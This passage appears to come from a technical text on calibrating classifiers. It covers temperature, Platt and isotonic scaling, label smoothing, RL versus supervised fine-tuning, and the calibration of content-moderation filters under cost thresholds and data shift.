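A developer can keep cross-entropy as the training loss and correct the classifier's probabilities afterwards, most commonly with temperature scaling. This takes almost no compute, so a different training loss is worth adopting for calibration only if it calibrates the classifier better than temperature scaling does.

### Fitting a temperature

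The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside some labelled examples before training.
2. Train the classifier on the rest, then freeze its weights.
3. Run the classifier on the held-out examples and store the logits.
4. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on those examples.
5. Divide the logits of every new message by this T before the softmax.

Guo and colleagues found the best T in about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. The held-out examples can be the same ones the developer uses to choose settings such as the learning rate.

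Suppose the three-class filter gives a message logits of 4 for safe, 2 for harassment and 1 for dangerous.

| Class | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0.980 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| Harassment | 2 | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| Dangerous | 1 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature doesn't change their order, and neither does the softmax. The filter therefore predicts "safe" at every temperature, so temperature scaling can't change its accuracy.

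With three or more classes, however, temperature scaling can change the ranking of messages by confidence. A message with logits of 0, −1 and −10 has a confidence of 0.731, and one with logits of 0, −1.8 and −1.8 has 0.752. At T = 2, these become 0.620 and 0.552, so moderators who recheck the least confident answers would now start with the second message. This can't happen with two classes, because confidence then depends only on the size of the difference between the two logits.

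For the 95%-accurate filter with a constant logit difference of 8, the best temperature is 2.72. It lowers the confidence from 0.9997 to 0.95 and the log loss on new messages from 0.400 to 0.199. In this simple case, fitting the temperature sets the confidence to the accuracy on the held-out examples. That accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by 2.2 percentage points with 100 examples and by 0.7 with 1,000.

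### Formal properties

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated. They prove that the log loss on the held-out examples is a convex function of 1/T, so the search for the best temperature can't get stuck in a local minimum. If the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong, there is a single best temperature. At that temperature, the average log loss equals the loss the rescaled model would have if its probabilities were correct.

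If the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, T falls towards zero and every answer becomes certain. This problem probably affected Qwen after fine-tuning on 32 film reviews. A 95%-accurate filter has a 36% chance of getting 20 held-out messages all right, so this is a real danger with small samples. One safeguard is to keep T at 1 or above. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) instead mixes the rescaled probabilities with uniform ones, giving the uniform ones a weight of 1/(n + 1) for n held-out examples. With 20 examples and two classes, this limits confidence to 0.976.

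For any single input, a higher temperature always spreads the probabilities more evenly. Mattei and Loureiro also point out that temperature scaling reaches a given entropy (a measure of uncertainty) with the smallest possible change to the original probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Temperature scaling has a less predictable effect on the average predicted probability over many inputs. Suppose a filter gives 98 messages a 0.01 probability of being unsafe and two messages 0.99. The probabilities add up to about 3 unsafe messages. Scaling with T = 2 raises the total to about 11, so a service that uses the filter to estimate how much harmful content it receives could get a badly wrong estimate.

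Mattei and Loureiro's main new result is that a correction that multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each must give the same probabilities as temperature scaling if it never changes the chosen class. A more flexible correction must either be nonlinear or change the chosen class for some inputs.

If a service returns only probabilities, a developer can use their logarithms in place of the logits and get the same result. When labels span several tokens, dividing the logits by T at every token isn't the same as rescaling the probabilities of whole labels. Mattei and Loureiro construct an example in which raising T at every token makes the overall distribution less spread out. It is safer to compute the class probabilities first and then apply the temperature to them.

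### Platt, vector and isotonic corrections

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, is for two-class problems. It fits two numbers, a and b, to the logit difference z:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

This is the two-class version of the scale and biases that Estienne and colleagues fitted, with a as the scale and b as the bias. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and constant, and matrix scaling lets each corrected logit depend on all the original logits.

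| Correction | Numbers to fit with K classes | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | logits that are too large or too small overall |
| Platt | 2 (two classes only) | the same, and a constant preference for one class |
| Vector | 2K | a different scale and preference for each class |
| Matrix | K² + K | errors in one logit that depend on the others |
| Isotonic | up to one level per held-out example | any distortion that keeps scores in the right order |

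Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose five held-out messages have "unsafe" scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The outcomes at 0.70 and 0.80 are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Five examples can't justify probabilities of 0 and 1, and the log loss is infinite if a later message with a score of 0.60 is unsafe.

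The constant b matters most when a model is wrong more often than it is right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports corrections to the confidence that eleven models stated in words on two tasks. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an ECE of 68.7% on science questions. Temperature scaling reduced it to 26.2% and Platt scaling to 3.0%. Temperature scaling did worse because it can't move a stated confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE about as much as Platt scaling, but it merged an average of 20 confidence levels into about five, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

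In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a model that chooses from a list had a median confidence of 0.999 on questions with at least eleven options. The fitted Platt correction (a = 0.25, b = −0.45) lowers a confidence of 0.999 to 0.78.

Guo and colleagues compared the corrections on networks that predate transformers. The table gives the ECE in percent for three text tasks and one image task.

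| Dataset | Classes | Held-out examples | None | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive or negative | 2 | 872 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| SST, five grades | 5 | 1,101 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 2,259 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5,000 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 25.5 | 5.0 |

On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images and made calibration worse than no correction. Isotonic regression did best on tasks with few classes. It did less well on the others, where it needs a separate function for each class and can change the predicted class. Vector scaling produced nearly the same multiplier for every class, so these networks' calibration errors were almost entirely errors of scale. Estienne and colleagues found the same for language models after fine-tuning, but not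 before.

The number of examples needed depends on the task, but temperature scaling needs the fewest, as long as they include some mistakes. Platt scaling needs examples of both classes, and vector scaling needs examples of every class. According to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling makes better use of a small sample than isotonic regression if its S-shaped curve fits the errors, but stays biased if it doesn't; isotonic regression can follow other shapes but overfits small samples.

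### Refine, then calibrate

If a temperature can correct the scale of the logits after training, training can focus on separating the classes. Berta and colleagues base a method on this idea. They show that the refinement term of the log loss is the loss that remains after the best possible correction of the probabilities. The calibration and refinement terms usually reach their minima at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss compromises between the two.

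Their method fits a temperature to the validation data after every epoch and records the log loss after rescaling. The developer keeps the epoch with the lowest rescaled loss and applies its temperature. For example, suppose the loss is 0.30 after epoch 10 and 0.40 after epoch 30, but rescaling reduces these to 0.28 and 0.24. Ordinary early stopping would keep epoch 10, while this method keeps epoch 30.

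A single temperature can't always remove the whole calibration term. Berta and colleagues prove that one is enough for a linear classifier when the two classes are equally common and their inputs follow bell curves of the same shape. In that case, the direction of the weight vector determines the refinement, and its length affects only the confidence. If one class is more common, the correction also needs Platt's constant b. This applies to message filters, since most messages are safe.

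They tested the method on image networks, with ten runs for each combination. Both log loss columns are for the rescaled model, so the difference comes only from the choice of epoch. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and network | Log loss, ordinary stopping | Log loss, new method | Accuracy, ordinary stopping | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
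| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The method gave small gains, lowering log loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and by almost nothing on SVHN. On tabular data, it helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were for validation. On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to show a clear benefit. Many fine-tuning sets for filters have fewer than 10,000 examples, and none of these experiments used a language model.

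Berta and colleagues also suggest the Brier score as a stopping criterion for developers who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch, because it reacts less to sudden overconfidence than log loss does. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this criterion worked as well as the full method, but on CIFAR-100 it was no better than ordinary stopping.

### Label smoothing

In the usual form of label smoothing, with a rate of β and K classes, the target is 1 − β + β/K for the correct class and β/K for each of the others. For two classes and β = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The training loss on an example is then lowest at a logit difference of 2.94, whereas without smoothing it keeps falling as the difference grows.

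A confidence of 0.95 happens to be right for the 95%-accurate filter, but the same smoothing rate would make a 99%-accurate filter underconfident. Smoothing also makes the loss improper. If the true probability of a class is q, the expected loss is lowest at a predicted probability of (1 − β)q + β/K rather than q. When q is 0.95, that prediction is 0.905.

Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing (β = 0.1). They tested each resulting model on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Smoothing reduced the ECE in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. For models trained on one of the datasets, smoothing reduced the ECE on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 5.0% to 1.2% for Llama 3 8B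 and from 34.1% to 2.0% for Gemma 2 2B.

The benefit was much smaller in the Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a large vocabulary combined with a small hidden state. The maximum size of the logits grows with the square root of the hidden state's length, and a larger vocabulary spreads probability over more tokens. Suppose the right token's logit can exceed all the others by at most 10. With two classes, its probability can reach 0.99995, but with 128,000 tokens it can't exceed 0.15 if the other logits are equal. A model under such a limit can't become overconfident, so smoothing has no overconfidence to correct.

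The limit matters only if the logits are that small. With a logit difference of 20 instead of 10, the probability could reach 0.9997 even with 128,000 tokens. Gemma 2 2B also fits this argument poorly, because it was very overconfident and gained the most from smoothing despite its small hidden state and even larger vocabulary. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the cap that Gemma 2 places on its logits, but that explanation is doubtful because a cap should make high confidence harder to reach.

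A classification head has only a few outputs, so the vocabulary limit doesn't apply to it. For a filter that reads label tokens, the developer should smooth over the labels alone. If the filter applies a softmax to just the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens, smoothing over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has almost no effect on its confidence. When the right answer is "safe", that smoothing gives "unsafe" a target below one in a million, so a model that matches the targets has a confidence of 0.999999 after the softmax.

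### Rescaling the forecasts of seven models

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) separates what rescaling can repair from what needs training. The study gave models a biological hypothesis and a series of experimental results, and asked for the probability that a further experiment would support the hypothesis. The hypotheses concerned the effects of drugs on cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and links between genetic variants and traits. Half of them were true, and a constant forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

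They tested four untrained systems and three versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 that they had trained on this task. For each system and each subject, they fitted Platt scaling to half of the test cases and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. The last column shows the AUROC before rescaling, which measures discrimination.

| System | Brier score | Brier score, rescaled | AUROC |
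|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct answer | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| Trained Qwen3, direct answer | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Trained Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Trained Qwen3, classification head | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |

Rescaling lowered the Brier scores of the untrained systems by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of the trained ones by only 0.001 to 0.007. Before rescaling, every untrained system did worse than the constant forecast, although all ranked the hypotheses better than chance. Their probabilities were too low on average, an error that the constant term in Platt scaling can correct.

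Rescaling changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, because it keeps forecasts in the same order within each subject and half of the data. Using two fitted numbers per subject, it reduced the gap in Brier score between Claude Opus 5 and the classifier from 0.100 to 0.029, so about 70% of the gap was due to scale. The rest reflects the classifier's better ranking of the hypotheses, which it learned from 96,000 training cases. Some test results had appeared as evidence in the training data, but leaving those cases out changed the trained models' average Brier scores by no more than 0.005.

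Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on cross-entropy and used a Brier reward for the two versions that state a probability in words. Before rescaling, those two versions were better calibrated, with a smoothed calibration error of about 0.03 compared with 0.07 for the classifier, but the classifier had the better Brier score both before and after rescaling. Training on the Brier score therefore doesn't guarantee the best Brier score. This isn't a clean test of the two losses, though, because the Brier-trained versions were also trained by reinforcement learning and wrote their forecasts as text.

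In another experiment, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two subjects and tested it on the third. The calibration term kept 58 to 86% of the improvement from training on all three subjects, while resolution kept almost none. The classifier had learned a suitable range of probabilities but not how to rank hypotheses in an unfamiliar subject. They acknowledge that the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every subject were true.

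### The baseline for Brier loss

The fair baseline for a classifier trained with Brier loss is the same model trained with cross-entropy and rescaled with one fitted temperature. Comparing it with uncorrected cross-entropy overstates the benefit of Brier loss, because fitting a temperature takes a fraction of a second and can give a similar improvement. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, rescaling removed most of Brier loss's advantage in ECE. Berta and colleagues cite a similar 2021 finding by Wang and colleagues that changing the training loss can improve calibration before rescaling but not after it.

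Training with Brier loss can also produce a better classifier if it improves refinement, which temperature scaling cannot do. A developer can test this by fitting a temperature to both models on the same held-out examples, then comparing their log loss or Brier score on new ones. The two remedies also work together. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports that a correction after training reduced the ECE of image networks even when they were trained with Brier loss or another loss meant to improve calibration.

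### Missing labels and shifted data

Rescaling needs labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on. Anyone who fine-tunes a classifier has labels, and Estienne and colleagues' recipe of training twice allows all of them to be used for training. The main difficulty arises when the held-out sample is so small that the classifier makes few or no mistakes on it. A training loss needs no separate sample. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) emphasises this advantage for medical images, where labels are scarce. In that study, a loss that penalised calibration error directly gave about the same calibration as temperature scaling. The case for Brier loss is weaker for small text datasets, because RoBERTa lost some accuracy with it in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

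A temperature can also become wrong when the data change. If the 95%-accurate filter is right only 85% of the time on a new kind of message, a temperature fitted to the old messages still gives a confidence of 0.95. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling only partly reduced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's overconfidence on unfamiliar data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a small classifier that judges whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The classifier's ECE was between 10 and 14% on familiar data and 81% on an outside benchmark.

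Brier loss does not guarantee against this either, because it also fits the probabilities to the training data. The most direct remedy is to label a sample of the new messages and refit the temperature. Without new labels, a developer can give more weight to the old held-out messages that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists the conditions for this. A given message must have the same chance of each label as before, and the old data must cover the kinds of message that now arrive. If users have started to disguise harmful requests in a way that never occurs in the old data, reweighting cannot show how often the filter gets them wrong.

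## Accuracy and calibration in deployed classifiers

Operators of a message filter usually use its confidence to decide whether to act on its answer automatically, send the message to a human reviewer or pass it to a larger model. If the confidence is poorly calibrated, they can choose badly even when the filter's answers are accurate.

### The cost of a wrong confidence

Suppose an error costs $10, and a review costs $3 and always finds the right answer. Acting on an answer that is right with probability p costs $10(1 − p) on average. Review is cheaper when this exceeds $3, that is, when p is below 0.70.

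The 1,000-message filter from the earlier sections gives 200 messages a confidence of 0.80, but only 60% of those answers are right. At a confidence of 0.80, the expected cost of acting on an answer is 2, less than the 3 it costs to review a message, so the operator automates these decisions. The true expected cost is 4, so automating all 200 decisions costs 800, which is 200 more than reviewing them. The filter's accuracy is 88% with or without this confidence error, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

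Miscalibration costs money only if it changes a decision. The filter has a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 95% on the other 800 messages, and automation is the right choice at either figure. Underconfidence can be expensive too. If a filter gives a confidence of 0.65 to answers that are right 90% of the time, the operator pays 3 for a review when automation would have cost 1.

The threshold also depends on the alternative to automation. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, a review costs 3.5 in total and the threshold falls to 0.65. If a larger model costs 0.5 per message and is right on 80% of the doubtful ones, passing a message to it costs 2.5 in total, which is less than the expected cost of automation when p is below 0.75. This calculation uses the larger model's accuracy on the doubtful messages, which is probably lower than its overall accuracy.

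*SafeLens* (2026) describes a video filter with a fast first stage that passes its less confident cases to a slower second stage. The first stage had an ECE of 5.4%, and a gap of 3.1 percentage points among predictions with confidence above 0.9. The developers chose the threshold by comparing the number of videos the first stage would keep with its accuracy on those videos.

### Choosing a threshold without calibration

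A developer with labelled data can also choose the threshold directly. In the example, raising it from 0.70 to 0.85 sends the 200 doubtful messages to review and avoids the loss, without changing any probability. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) proves that one way of choosing a threshold on held-out data still limits risk when the scores are miscalibrated. In its experiments, recalibration lowered the ECE from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of automated cases by at most 2.5 percentage points. Efficiency depended mainly on how well the scores ranked the cases.

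Calibration becomes more useful when the costs change. If a review now costs 4.5, the formula gives a threshold of 0.55 for a calibrated filter, so the operator should automate messages that the filter classifies correctly 60% of the time. An operator who had set a threshold of 0.85 on uncalibrated scores would have to go back to the labelled data to find a new one.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter filter that checks text and images in a single pass. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature reduced this to 1.5%. When the filter referred the least confident half of cases elsewhere, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. This fall depends on how the filter ranks cases by confidence, although Na credits calibration. A temperature doesn't change the order of two-class confidences,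 so the filter would have referred the same half before and after rescaling.

Calibration would help in deciding whether referring half of the cases is worth the money. The figures imply an error rate of 28.9% in the referred half. With the costs above, acting on those answers without review would cost 2.89 each on average, slightly less than a review. Referring the whole half would therefore lose a little money, while referring only the cases with confidence below 0.70 would save some.

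One filter in Na's comparison writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. When it was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless cases, it kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also reports that reasoning can raise accuracy while lowering recall under strict limits on false alarms.

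### Why there is no conflict in principle

Any classifier can be perfectly calibrated, even by the strictest definition, if its developer knows how often each class occurs among the inputs that get each vector of probabilities. The developer replaces each vector with those frequencies. This changes a prediction only where another class is more frequent than the predicted one, so any change raises accuracy. With enough labelled data and a flexible enough correction, calibration therefore never reduces accuracy.

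Accuracy and calibration can still conflict because of limited data, restrictions on the model or the way developers train it. For example, the two can be best at different epochs, but developers can avoid choosing between them by refining the model first and calibrating it afterwards. The reward can also cause a conflict, and adding a Brier term to the correctness reward makes the two goals compatible at the optimum.

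In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions, and trained a 0.6-billion-parameter filter on all the versions. An extra loss penalised the squared gap between the filter's confidence on one version and the average probability it gave the right label on the others. It penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence.

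They then trained the filter without this loss and tested both versions on three unfamiliar benchmarks. The table shows the ECE and the F1 score as percentages. The F1 score combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are unsafe.

| Benchmark | F1, with the loss | F1, without | ECE, with the loss | ECE, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 66.4 | 66.0 | 7.9 | 26.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench (custom policies) | 64.8 | 66.8 | 10.0 | 38.1 |
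| DynaBench (custom policies) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 5.9 | 25.4 |

F1 fell by at most 2 points, while the ECE fell by 18 to 28 points. The better calibrated version also left less work for reviewers because it accepted 73 to 78% of cases, compared with 34 to 42% for the other version. However, the other version had a higher F1 on the cases it accepted.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

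Yaldiz and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found a much clearer conflict between two training methods. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions) or OpenAI Moderation (content moderation). They also tested each model on a related dataset it had not been trained on, OpenBookQA or XSTest.

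With SFT, the models were trained with cross-entropy to give the answer directly. With reinforcement learning, they wrote out their reasoning first and were rewarded only for correctness. Confidence was the probability of the answer token. The table gives percentages averaged over the three model sizes and includes results for the modified reinforcement learning described below.

| Test data | Accuracy: SFT | Accuracy: RL | Accuracy: modified RL | ECE: SFT | ECE: RL | ECE: modified RL |
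|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 7.4 | 18.7 | 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.9 | 91.1 | 92.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 86.5 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| XSTest | 83.0 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 10.3 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning were about 3 percentage points more accurate on average than those trained with SFT, but their ECE was about twice as high. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, SFT reduced the ECE from 29.9% to 7.4%, while reinforcement learning reduced it to 24.4%. Reinforcement learning mostly improved that model's accuracy. Its ECE was 92% of its error rate before reinforcement learning and 93% after, so it was still almost certain of nearly every answer.

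To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the original models. The models gave the answer token a probability above 0.99 in between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the responses a model already produces, and these models produced hardly any moderately confident answers for it to strengthen.

They then tested what determines the answer token. They took a question that the model had answered with near certainty and replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the answer from the inserted reasoning in 92 to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. This suggests that the model mainly copies the answer token from the conclusion of the text before it.

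The uncertainty may instead lie in which reasoning the model writes. If 70 of 100 sampled lines of reasoning end in "unsafe" and the other 30 in "safe", the model's overall probability of "unsafe" is 0.70, even though each response's final token has a probability near 1. Sampling several responses could recover the 0.70, but it takes much more compute and may not always work. When Na resampled the reasoning of the filter described above, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so agreement between samples would also have suggested near certainty.

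### A loss on the answer token

The modified method applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the reasoning and a separate cross-entropy loss to the answer token. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen answer if it is right, and equal probabilities for all options if it is wrong. Yaldiz and colleagues chose the uniform target because pushing the token's probability any lower could make the final answer contradict the reasoning.

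The new method had a lower ECE than ordinary reinforcement learning in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but a lower ECE than SFT in only three. Its accuracy was higher than SFT's in all 12, so it did better than SFT on both measures in those three.

The uniform target keeps the model overconfident even at the minimum of the loss. If an answer is right with probability q and there are K options, the average target for the chosen answer is

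$$q + \frac{1-q}{K}.$$

With two options, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an average target of 0.85. A two-class filter that reached this minimum would have an ECE of half its error rate. On OpenAI Moderation, error rates were 10.4 to 11.5%, so the ECE would be 5.2 to 5.8%. The measured ECEs were 7.1 to 8.7%, so the choice of target may explain most of the remaining calibration error.

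The main comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning on overconfidence from the effect of answering after reasoning, because the SFT models answered directly and the others reasoned first. The original models were already nearly certain after reasoning, which points to the second effect.

### Preference-tuned models and an accuracy threshold

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied models further trained on people's choices between two answers. This training tends to make a model's preference for one answer stronger than the share of people who prefer it would justify. The researchers argue that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

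They also propose a theory of when calibration costs accuracy. Let A* be the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than A* can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but any model more accurate than A* must have a positive ECE. They leave open the value of A* for real models, and the 60% in their illustration is an assumption.

The second claim is true by definition, because a perfectly calibrated model above A* would raise A*. It also doesn't show that any model exceeds A*. Two of the paper's theorems assume a model that can represent any distribution. For such a model, replacing probabilities with frequencies would make even the most accurate version perfectly calibrated, so no model could exceed A*. A trade-off of this kind therefore requires some restriction on what the model can represent or learn.

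Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 3,000 questions from three datasets. One method trained each model only on the answers. The other also trained it on the question text and added a penalty for calibration error. The researchers applied temperature scaling to the original models. The table gives results in percent on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets.

| Model | ECE: original | ECE: temperature | ECE: answers only | ECE: with questions | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: answers only | Accuracy: with questions |
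|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 83.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 60.2 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 62.1 | 66.1 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 83.0 |

Training on the answers improved both accuracy and calibration. Adding the questions raised accuracy by another 15 to 19 points but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE). Xiao and colleagues think the two goals conflict in this region, but overfitting could also explain the result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data, adding the questions improved accuracy by no more than 0.2 points for any of the four models and raised the ECE for all of them. Fitting a temperature after this training might also have lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy.

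Training on the calibration penalty alone reduced the ECE almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, which is chance level with four options.

### How well calibrated moderation models are

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine message filters on 12 benchmarks. On users' prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On chatbots' responses, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI Moderation and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

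Most of these filters were overconfident, but not in every test. On prompts that attackers had rewritten to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 implies an error rate of at most 13.4%, and overconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE higher than the error rate. If the F1 and ECE describe the same predictions, the filter must have been underconfident on many of them, and a temperature above 1 would have made its calibration worse.

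*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 filters, including several newer ones. The table shows six of the 13. F1 is an average over six benchmarks, and the other measures are averages over those six plus a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe.

| Filter | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1% | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8% | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
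| Granite Guardian 5B | 82.3% | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8% | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9% | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |

Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than twice the 0.69 it would get by giving every message a 50% probability of being unsafe, but its Brier score is far better than the 0.25 it would get that way. This suggests that it made some extremely confident mistakes. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked unsafe messages above safe ones better on average than any other filter in the study, but its ECE was higher than that of several weaker classifiers.

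Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard had the highest F1 and the best result on all three probability measures. It hides parts of the message and measures how well it can reconstruct them under each label, instead of predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe" from the message. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit of "unsafe". Lek and colleagues trained the model with both cross-entropy on this logit and a loss for reconstructing the text under the correct label.

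ECEs from different studies are hard to compare. For the smallest Qwen3Guard, Pham and colleagues report an average ECE of 6.5% on eight tests of prompts and responses, while Lek and colleagues report 16.6%. The test sets differ, and Lek and colleagues ran the model in its "strict" mode.

### When the mix of classes changes

Calibration can also get worse after release. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, distinguishes two common kinds of change in the data. In label shift, the class frequencies change, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability that a given input belongs to each class stays the same.

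Label shift has an exact correction if the developer knows the class frequencies. If the unsafe share was π in the old data and is π′ now, the odds of "unsafe" for each message change by a constant factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a filter is calibrated on data in which half of the messages are unsafe, but only 2% of real traffic is. Correcting for this difference multiplies the odds that a message is unsafe by 1/49, which temperature scaling can't do. The correction lowers a message's probability of being unsafe from 0.98 to 0.50. At a blocking threshold of 0.8, the uncorrected filter would block this message and the corrected one would let it through.

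The new share often has to come from unlabelled messages. Counting the flagged ones gives a biased answer. If the filter catches 90% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, it flags 6.7% of traffic in which only 2% is unsafe. Moreo describes a simple correction, which subtracts the false alarm rate and divides by the difference between the two rates:

$$\hat\pi' = \frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05} = 0.02$$

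The formula works only under label shift. Suppose users learn to disguise harmful requests and the filter now catches 45% of them. It then flags 5.8% of traffic, and the formula estimates an unsafe share of 0.9%. Harmful traffic would appear to have fallen by half, when in fact the filter has become much worse at catching it.

### When the messages or the chatbot change

Covariate shift can damage calibration even if no individual message becomes more or less likely to be unsafe. In the earlier example, two kinds of message share a score of 0.98. If only the kind that is safe 96% of the time keeps arriving, that score becomes too high.

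A new format can affect calibration much more. In Pham and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2 to 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but 40 to 49% on agent logs and custom policies. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, the newly trained filter had ECEs of 22, 21 and 12% when its temperature was fitted to their own validation data, and lower ECEs of 8, 10 and 6% when it was trained with the calibration loss.

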